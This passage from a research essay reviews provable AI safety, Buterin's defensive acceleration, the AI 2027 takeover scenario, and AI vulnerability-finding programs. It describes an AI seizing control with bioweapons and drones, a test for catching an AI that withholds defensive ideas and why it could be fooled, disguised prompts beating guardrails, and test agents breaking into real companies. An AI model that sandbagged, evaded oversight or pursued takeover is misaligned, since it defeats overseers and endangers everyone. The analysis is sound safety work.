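Four of this paper's authors trace it to the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley, where they realized how similar their research plans were. Dalrymple thanks Drexler for a 2023 model of AI systems that separates specification, problem-solving and checking. The paper cites Bostrom's 2002 work in a list of warnings about AI, not as a source for the idea of steering the order of inventions. Drexler's documented influence on the paper comes from his later work on AI rather than from active shields.

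### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both papers in 2024. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about the physical world can only be as good as the model and measurements behind it.

Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of its landing system, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. He cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

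Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The necessary data are also missing. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of one cubic millimeter of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Society may be even harder to model, since a chatbot's true statement can mislead people when repeated out of context, and no model can predict everyone who might repeat it that way.

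This argument is convincing against one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is safe. But they also propose a much easier goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. A still stricter machine would make only sequences on an approved list. Neither requires simulating a human body. The first would miss new pathogens, and the second would block a lot of useful research, so biologists would have to decide which mistake is worse.

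Dickson's other practical objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and a chatbot's users can't inspect the computer running it. He concludes that such proofs would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tamper-detecting hardware might make some of these inspections unnecessary, but Tegmark and Omohundro themselves listed it among the unsolved problems.

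### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusions. He accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to use. He expected this to change as AI made proofs easy to produce and attackers more dangerous, although he thought the transition might involve "great hardship and loss of life". Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he doubted whether it would help with models and specifications in time.

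On models, Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have formal models for their own fields. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof of safety might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Omohundro's reply answers that worry but not Dickson's, because knowing the laws isn't enough to calculate what a virus will do. In the discussion that followed, one reader doubted that anyone who hadn't seen the experiments could work out from quantum theory how water freezes under pressure.

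Omohundro then described a narrower aim, to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals, and social institutions that resist manipulation. The proofs would show that a specified class of attackers can't break specified rules. Most of this survives Dickson's critique, because engineers can describe a cryptographic key far more precisely than a healthy human body. The exception is social institutions, because nobody has a comparable model of them.

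Another participant explained why it is much easier for programmers to prove that their own program resists attack than to prove that it will never harm another program. The second proof would require knowing the flaws of every system the program might contact, including an old database server that fails after a series of harmless requests. Proof is therefore better suited to protecting a target than to certifying that a tool is harmless. In the bioterrorism example, engineers could plausibly prove that a synthesis machine obeys its list of forbidden sequences, but not that everything else it makes is safe.

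Even perfect protection of existing infrastructure would not stop an AI from building its own elsewhere. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". The final designs he had in mind would require every AI to run under a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the greatest danger would come before such a system existed.

### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026 the American standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt (NIST, 2026). Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to make a chatbot refuse certain requests, such as writing malware. The proof applies only to these guardrails, so it does not rule out provable safety altogether.

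*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument uses statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the guardrails block. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and the guardrails block infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for most blocked prompts.

Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A short program could then search all blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof for some x, and print that x. Apart from a fixed set of instructions, this program stores only n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. Once n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits but still prints x, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify such a statement,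 although infinitely many are true.

This theorem limits what anyone can prove about the length of programs. It doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails. The theorem applies even to a chatbot that answers ten approved, harmless questions and refuses everything else, yet no prompt will get a harmful answer from it. The conclusion is probably true of chatbots that accept any question in ordinary language, but the evidence for that is attackers' continued success in finding new ways to disguise a request.

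The proof does not affect formal verification of ordinary software either. Gödel showed that any sufficiently powerful and consistent set of axioms leaves some truths unproved, but an engineer only needs to prove a particular statement about a particular program. NIST itself contrasts AI with "traditional deterministic software", in which unknown flaws have been hard to find and exploit. It recommends that AI developers keep searching for harmful prompts, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, so that an attack takes more resources than the attacker has.

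If anything, unreliable chatbot guardrails strengthen the case for verified infrastructure, because no prompt can make a chatbot read a file that a correctly verified operating system blocks it from opening.

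## Defensive acceleration: from essay to movement, 2023–2026

Tegmark and Omohundro relied on proofs of safety, but Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, proposed a much broader program of defense against pandemics, thieves and governments as well as AI. He cared as much about who would control a defense as about whether it would work.

### A reply to the accelerationists

Buterin was replying to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to drive its development. Supporters of the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, wanted much the same. Buterin's reply was 10,000 words long, according to Fortune (2023).

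Buterin agreed with much of this. The two world wars are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the past century, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. So he thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm. But he didn't think markets would choose the right technologies on their own. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because decades of worry about the climate led companies and governments to pay for research.

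He thought AI needed special care because it might become more intelligent than people and kill them all. He also feared it would help a small group rule. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and similar tools might let 500 people, or a board of five, control a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers, who might refuse an order, but an army of robots would remove that check.

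In November 2023, the month Buterin published the essay, OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave no details of its reasons until employees threatened to quit en masse. This added to Buterin's distrust of small groups. He also ran nine polls asking whether people would rather see one organization get advanced AI ten years before anyone else, or a ten-year delay for everybody. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, sympathized but pointed out that people who follow Buterin tend to like decentralized alternatives already.

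### Four kinds of defense

Buterin sorted defenses into four groups:

- Physical defense protects people and infrastructure from disasters and attacks. He considers infrastructure that doesn't depend on long supply chains the most underrated kind, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation.
- Biological defense prevents disease or slows its spread, with air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection, and vaccines that people can make locally.
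- Cyber defense covers attacks where reasonable people would agree who the attacker is, such as a break-in to somebody's digital wallet. Examples are the separate security chips in phones and browsers that keep a web application away from the computer's files.
- Informational defense covers cases where people may disagree about who is attacking whom, as with misinformation. He admires Community Notes, a system on Twitter that displays corrections approved by users from across the political spectrum.

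Formal verification suits the third group best, because an engineer can specify who may spend the money in a wallet, whereas nobody can write a specification for a misleading political claim.

### Why easy defense might keep people free

Buterin argues that free societies last longer where defense is easy. Switzerland leaves a lot of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks it has survived partly because its mountains are hard to invade. The people of Zomia, a highland region described by the anthropologist James C. Scott, also used mountains to stay independent. Buterin calls the flat Eurasian steppes the opposite of a "governance utopia". Technology could give other places the kind of protection that mountains provide.

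He also thinks that groups without a central authority find it hard to decide whom to punish. When he advised Gitcoin Grants, which uses small donations to decide how to divide money among public projects, he proposed that donors could also pay a dollar to take money away from a project they thought harmful, and many people hated the idea. Good defenses make some of these decisions unnecessary. If vaccines arrive faster, there is less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and if the internet is more secure, there is less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers.

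This second argument seems stronger than the geographical one. Imperial Japan was an island power, and it wasn't free. Castles also made defense easier, but they helped lords dominate the people who lived around them. In *d/acc*, an essay published a year after the first, Buterin (2025) says he wants the defense of Switzerland and not that of "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". So a defense must stop attackers without giving its owner power over everyone else.

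### What d/acc adds to differential development

Buterin credits earlier work for the rest of the idea. He tells effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, that d/acc is "a re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He also recommends the 2022 paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, who had adapted the idea from Bostrom.

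D/acc adds the requirement that defensive technology be decentralized, which rules out the surveillance Bostrom had recommended in 2002. Under d/acc, a surveillance network is unacceptable even if it stops attacks, because whoever runs it gains power over everybody else.

In his second essay, Buterin tested the program by dropping one element at a time. Without the preference for defense, d/acc becomes a decentralized version of e/acc. Many people get powerful tools, but if the tools favor attackers, everyone lives with a constant risk of catastrophe. Somebody may also take power by offering protection and then never give it up.

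Dropping decentralization leads to Bostrom's freedom tag. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which he says may have come from government-funded research, and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne. The first claim is disputed, but the second is enough to show that a central authority's error can affect everyone at once.

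Dropping acceleration means trying to slow technology down, which deprives people of its benefits and gives an advantage to whoever cheats. Buterin grants that restraint has so far limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think such strategies can work forever.

The test explains why he wants all three elements, but it doesn't show that people can always have them together. If a weapon appeared that only central control could stop, people would have to give up either defense or decentralization, and the essay has no general rule for choosing between them.

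### Formal verification and the endgame of cybersecurity

Buterin didn't mention formal verification in his first essay. He wrote at length about zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing others. For example, someone could prove her citizenship without revealing her identity. But such a proof doesn't show that a program is correct.

Buterin mentions formal verification three times in his second essay, always in passing, as one useful tool among dozens. In a story set in 2042, personal AI assistants check formal proofs that privacy software works before their owners share health data. Elsewhere, he lists formal verification among the technologies that would help both blockchains and wider society, and among the reasons to expect better cybersecurity.

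In July 2025, Buterin (2025) argued in *My response to AI 2027* that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. If everyone can use AI agents that find bugs or formally verify code, developers will run them before releasing a program, and attackers will have nothing to find. He expects bugs to survive where people's intentions are too complicated to state exactly, and in programs that aren't critical to security, whose makers would rather add features. But he thinks neither exception applies to an attack on a machine that keeps people alive.

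Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most of the very smart people in the field. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. He took the trend from a survey by an AI research tool, and it assumes top-quality security techniques. This is weak evidence, and a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer bugs, because if the rate halves while programs double in length, each program has as many bugs as before.

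He makes a more persuasive point in his first essay. Anyone who could hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. Still, people who hold a fortune in a wallet have an unusually good reason to protect it. Better checks before a release also don't protect old software already in use.

Physical conflict is a harder case, since nuclear weapons give attackers an enormous advantage. Buterin argued in a 2024 interview that one field can favor offense without disaster, because others that favor defense can compensate. This might be true of armies, but not of every threat, since a secure computer won't protect anyone from an airborne virus.

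### What the movement has done

Some defensive acceleration work began before the term existed. In 2021, a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu paid for two organizations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first responded to the Covid crisis and then built up medical research in India. Balvi funds defenses against airborne disease, including vaccines, cheap tests, air-quality monitoring and a system for detecting epidemics from public data. Buterin says Balvi funds only open-source projects, which puts the decentralization requirement into practice.

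Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, set up a program for defensive startups called "def/acc". 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, directed listeners to it when it interviewed Buterin in 2024. On November 14, 2024, Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, held a one-day d/acc summit in Bangkok on subjects ranging from cryptocurrency security to biological defense and longevity. Buterin called it the first significant d/acc event and was pleased that people from very different fields took an interest in one another's work. The movement also has a podcast, In The Clouds, which discussed his second essay.

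Buterin's account of the first year is encouraging but hard to evaluate. He mentions progress on open-source vaccines, Community Notes, prediction markets and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government IDs. He had already praised several of these in the first essay, so d/acc did not start them. His examples also show only activity, and a count of infections prevented or break-ins stopped would be better evidence that the world had become harder to attack.

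### Who pays, and who benefits

Nielsen admired the first essay but thought it left out how to make safety more profitable. Buterin had urged developers to build profitable things that also help humanity, and Nielsen replied that this appeals to their values when the problem is incentives. The makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, presumably because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic.

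Decentralization makes this problem worse, as Buterin later acknowledged. A company often makes money by controlling something that others need, and d/acc tries to prevent that kind of control. The leading projects in most of d/acc's fields, including vaccines, are proprietary. His main answer, apart from legal liability for harm done with AI, is better funding for public goods, meaning projects that benefit many people but have no obvious way to charge them.

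His latest scheme, deep funding, is meant to make the decisions easier. People are bad at judging the total value of a good cause. In a well-known study, they offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Under deep funding, each juror instead answers a few narrow questions, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models estimate the answers to all the other questions, and the system gives the most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. This might divide a budget more sensibly, but it doesn't raise the money.

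Nielsen also raised the problem of technologies that serve both offense and defense, such as nuclear weapons, which their owners often describe as defensive. Buterin had anticipated this problem, comparing "defense" to "freedom", a word that is also ambiguous at the edges but still useful. The comparison is a reasonable argument for the principle, but it won't help a funder assess a borderline technology.

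Another of Nielsen's comments is central to the second requirement. He argues that almost nobody can rewrite an open-source browser, even though everybody is allowed to, so power stays with the people who make the tools. If he is right, publishing the code of a defensive system isn't enough to decentralize it.

A day later he added his main concern, "recipes for ruin", which are black-ball technologies that would be trivial to make if people knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if there are none. If there are some, he thinks the only workable policy is probably to avoid discovering them, and d/acc gives no guidance on how to do that.

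### Too little time

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that building all these defenses might be a good plan if strong AI were fifty years away, but that if AGI arrives in three years and superintelligence three years after that, people must also slow down the dangerous technology.

He largely conceded the point. In 2023 he had offered little more than vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. Now he was willing to consider regulation, including, if milder rules weren't enough, a way to pause most of the world's industrial AI hardware, but he regarded such measures as stopgaps. Defenses would have to provide the lasting protection, and he matched one to each of three ways an AI might take over:

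| How the AI takes over | Defense |
|---|---|
| It hacks computers | Cyber |
| It creates a "super-plague" | Biological |
| It persuades people to trust it, or to distrust each other | Informational |

The table has no row for physical force, although physical defense is one of his four kinds. An AI that commanded an army of robots wouldn't need to hack, infect or persuade anybody.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

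In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI within a few years. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

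Buterin thought it unrealistic that the scenario's leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same, even though medicine can cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and filters in people's buildings.

Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity in the airways by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 18. Somebody with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 reduces that to 0.83, so the disease would die out. But Buterin's overall range is 10 to 20, and a factor of 10 would leave each person infecting 1.5 others, so measles would keep spreading. The calculation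 also assumes that people stay home as soon as they receive a warning. If a biological weapon caused no symptoms, the warnings would depend on monitors that detect new viruses in the environment.

Buterin thinks such defenses could deter an AI already in a powerful position from launching a biological attack, by making the attack likely enough to fail, at least partly. He doesn't claim they would win a biological war. Deterrence works only if the AI doesn't control every police force, can't hack all the defenses at once, and can't persuade everybody that defense is unnecessary. He wants people to have their own AI to help them resist persuasion, one that is loyal to them and almost as capable as the AI trying to persuade them. If time is short, he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most.

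Buterin preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it to attack, but would have much less use for an air filter. For similar reasons, he opposed racing to build a single dominant AI. He still wanted to slow down superintelligence, and he called his own arguments speculative.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defense and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he denied that people would have a loyal AI to help them. In the scenario's darker ending, nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal to anyone. The leading company, OpenBrain, absorbs or crushes its competitors, and the AIs that design the filters and vaccines are the same ones that plan to take over. Those AIs could fund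 many impressive defenses and neglect only the ones that would stop them.

Buterin had made a similar argument himself in 2023. He doubted that a balance of power among superintelligent AIs would last, though his later reply to *AI 2027* relies on one. The leading program's share of Ethereum's network had fallen from above 70% to under 45%, but only because developers worked to keep any one program from running most of it. He thought nobody could restore the balance once AIs were stronger than people. He preferred to connect AI closely to human minds, eventually through brain implants.

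In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo answered that people rarely agree on which ideas are best, so the AI's omissions would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson's test seems most useful for an AI only slightly better than the experts, because the experts could not notice that the AI had left out an idea if none of them had thought of it.

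Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's reply, objected more generally by asking why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous. One missing product is weak evidence, but it supports Nielsen's view that people underinvest in safety.

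Kokotajlo also rejected "armor the sheep" as a general rule. He argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armor. Buterin had conceded in 2023 that nobody wants to live in literal body armor, so they seem to disagree mostly about how many dangers, like murder, require stopping attackers rather than protecting every potential victim. Kokotajlo counted superintelligence among these dangers. He argued that France might harden its power grid against any hacker and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

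He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of about five pages, running to 2035, in which defense succeeds even though corporate and political leaders trust a hostile AI. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who could build the loyal AI assistants, because nobody would know how until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be working to stop them.

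## AI that finds software flaws: help for attackers or defenders? 2019–2026

Buterin's prediction that AI will leave hackers nothing to find can come true only if defenders fix almost every flaw first. Garfinkel and Dafoe had found that growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later. In 2019 they thought that automated search for flaws could follow the same pattern.

The pattern isn't universal. When a warship defends itself against missiles, adding missiles on both sides probably always helps the attacker, because the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors. Software is more favorable to the defender, provided that developers don't add flaws faster than they remove them, because a program has a finite number of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, but they took their theory from military studies and don't cite him.

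### Why fixing 90% of the flaws is not enough

Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated how many unfixed flaws an attacker can expect to have. Since one may be enough for a break-in, it is also useful to know his chance of having at least one. Suppose a program has n flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability d. If the two search independently, the attacker can use any given flaw with probability a(1 − d), and his chance of having at least one usable flaw is

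P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^n.

For a program with 100 flaws and an attacker who finds half of them, the results are:

| Share of flaws the defender fixes | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance that he has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

Fixing 90 out of 100 flaws gives a defender almost no protection against this attacker. Nearly all the benefit comes from fixing the last few. Larger programs are harder to protect, since a defender facing 1,000 flaws must fix 99.9% of them to reduce the attacker's chance of success to 39%.

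The model overstates the risk to software with several layers of protection. An attacker who must break through four layers, with an independent 39% chance of having a usable flaw in each, gets through all four only about 2% of the time.

### When both sides use the same AI

If attackers and defenders use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe expected to favor the defender. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which the defender fixes 90% and the attacker finds half. If the two search independently, the attacker has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the attacker still finds half of all flaws but only 5% of those the defender missed, that chance falls to 39%.

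This advantage disappears if the attacker gets a better model than the one the defender used. It also depends on fixing flaws quickly. A defender who finds 99% of the flaws but has installed fixes for only 90% of those has fixed only 89.1% of all the flaws, and the attacker's chance of success is back above 99%. Overlap between the flaws the two AIs find then helps the attacker, because his AI will tend to find the ones waiting for repair.

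Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw, since an attacker can compare the old program with the new one and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out such delays because it has only one round. They guessed that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, but they hadn't studied this in depth.

### Firefox and OpenBSD

By early 2026 AI could find serious flaws in software that experts had examined for years. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, on the Firefox web browser. The model could reproduce many old Firefox flaws, but they might have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to find new ones.

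The AI reported its first Firefox vulnerability after 20 minutes. Within two weeks it had found 22, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. That was equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla fixed most of the 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, which it shipped to hundreds of millions of users.

Opus 4.6 was much worse at using the flaws. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it built a working attack only twice, and both attacks worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage but didn't expect it to last long.

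It lasted about a month. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer Anthropic model, which produced 181 working attacks (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, so the attacks threatened only people who had not updated.

Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start. An attacker could report a start about two billion positions away, far enough to overflow the computer's 32-bit arithmetic. The start then appeared to be both before the gap and after the newest data. OpenBSD deleted the only gap on its list, tried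 to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it this way until the developers fixed the flaw. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and also found several dozen other problems. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Many criminal groups could afford such a search if they had the model.

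Programming languages designed to prevent memory errors help, but they don't eliminate them. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that was written in such a language and keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The flaw was in a passage where the developers had turned off the language's protection, which is sometimes necessary in programs that control hardware. A mathematical proof could rule out a whole class of flaws at once, but most of the work in 2026 consisted of finding and fixing flaws one at a time.

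### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Anthropic didn't say how many of these the partners had fixed.

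Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anybody can read and which volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals for this work. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November:

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
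| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share with a released fix | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws with a fix doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported six or seven new flaws for each one that maintainers fixed. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, tens of thousands of which the company had not yet reported. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and judged 94% of those to be real.

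Anthropic gave three reasons for the slow start in May. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes a flaw, some had probably released fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period can't explain the November figures, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, only 39% of those flaws had been fixed more than five months later. Unannounced fixes may still account for part of the gap.

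Some of the flaws may also be less serious than Anthropic rated them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's ratings with those of project maintainers for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, and only one was a real vulnerability. Overloaded volunteers may therefore be right to leave some reports for later.

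Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But he also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 fixes when its detailed ledger showed only 202. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders could not check the company's claims. The ledger will eventually allow some checking. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic didn't alter them, though not that the flaw was serious.

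Companies that repair their own code work much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product, used a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these customers not having to wait for volunteers. Finding flaws no longer seems to be the main constraint, at least for open-source software.

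A released fix doesn't protect people until they install it. The dashboard's "patched" count includes every fix a maintainer has released, and Anthropic notes that this doesn't guarantee wide installation. Browsers usually update quickly, but a library may be part of hundreds of other products whose makers must each issue an update. These totals don't measure the share of flaws fixed on the machines people use, which is the number that matters in the model above.

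### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. In June 2026 it added a project to help volunteers repair flaws, because "discovery alone does not protect users", according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI's partner, the security company Trail of Bits, had warned of "a firehose of security findings", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. OpenAI said more than 30 projects had agreed to take part, including curl and the programming language Python.

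OpenAI has publicized Daybreak's results mainly as individual cases, so its repair rate is hard to compare with Glasswing's. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs from web pages, and more than 10 flaws in the software behind Safari. In August OpenAI announced two more high-severity Chrome flaws. It reported that Google had fixed one, while the details of the other remained confidential.

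Some of the Daybreak cases are relevant to whether different searchers find the same flaws. Older evidence suggested that they usually don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover a flaw that a defender has found. They also cite a 2017 RAND study that supported his argument but was not conclusive.

Two cases from 2026 suggest more overlap. OpenAI's coding tool flagged patterns that matched four of six flaws later confirmed in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use. Mozilla also fixed a Firefox flaw found by OpenAI's model two days before a contest in which hackers win prizes for breaking into popular products. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which suggests but doesn't prove that several of them had been relying on that flaw. Garrity's study also hints at overlap, since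 maintainers had fixed 18 of Anthropic's findings before Anthropic reported them.

These cases are encouraging for defenders, but they don't show how many flaws remain. If OpenAI's tool had searched dnsmasq independently of the people who found the six flaws, finding four of them would suggest that it finds about two-thirds of all flaws there, far too few to stop the attacker in the model. If the searchers all notice the same kinds of flaw, the overlap is no guide to how many flaws of other kinds remain.

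### Power stations can't update overnight

Software flaws take longest to fix in substations and power plants, where a break-in could do some of the most harm. The trade magazine POWER explains that installing a fix there often requires a planned outage, help from the equipment's manufacturer and a regulator's approval. Months or years can pass after a flaw is discovered before it is fixed. Many of these systems also run software written long before designers worried about hackers.

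Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 more organizations in June 2026, including some in power, water and health care. The company predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On that timeline, a utility that takes 18 months to install a fix would remain exposed for 6 to 12 months after those models arrive. A browser maker that ships fixes in two weeks could use almost all of the time before then to find and fix flaws.

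In 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real companies, so the danger extends beyond criminals. Leo Simonovich, who runs industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER that operators should treat these incidents as near misses. He summed up the problem as "minutes to exploit, months to recover" and expected AI to make part of it worse, because many software makers would respond to the large number of newly discovered flaws by repairing only their current products and ending support for older ones, which utilities may still be running.

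Simonovich recommends protections that don't depend on fixing each flaw. An operator can allow only approved programs to run, and can divide its network so that an intruder in the billing office can't reach a turbine's controls. These added layers help because an attacker who has found one flaw must then find another. They would help less if every layer had the same flaw.

In August 2026 the research organization RAND proposed a series of technical meetings to help operators keep up. *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026), which sets out the proposal, draws on discussions with more than two dozen experts. In cycles of four to six weeks, people from different industries would examine what AI can currently do and review the findings of Glasswing, Daybreak and similar programs. Each cycle would produce concrete guidance for operators who want to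 start checking their software with AI.

The short cycle makes sense when a model's abilities can change as much as they did between March and April 2026. But operators still have to install the fixes, and a plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year will go through about ten cycles between shutdowns. The meetings would probably be most useful if they produced a short list of repairs for operators to make at the next shutdown and a plan for protecting everything else until then.

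### Who should get the model first?

Glasswing applies a simple version of differential technological development by giving defenders a dangerous tool before attackers have it. Anthropic's two updates on the program don't mention that idea or d/acc, so the resemblance doesn't establish that either one influenced it.

Starting with large companies helps many people at once, because a single repair to Windows or a major cloud service protects everyone who uses it. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its newer partners could affect more than 100 million people. But MacStories' *Claude Mythos Preview Will Only Secure Part of the Internet* pointed out in April that giving access only to a select group would leave the rest exposed. A small company that makes control software for waterworks may have nobody to search its code for flaws before attackers do. Anthropic says that hundreds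 of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

OpenAI says it committed $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak over six months for groups that include local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and open-source maintainers. This should help them find flaws and write repairs, but they may still lack the staff to test a repair or be unable to take a system offline to install it.

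Early access also gives a lot of power to the companies that grant it. Anthropic decides who may protect themselves with its best tool, and it holds details of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software. Anyone who stole that list could use it to attack the software. Buterin's requirement that defenses be decentralized is meant to prevent this kind of dependence. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) raises a related concern that electricity, transport and communications increasingly rely on AI, while investment in AI is concentrated in a handful of private companies.

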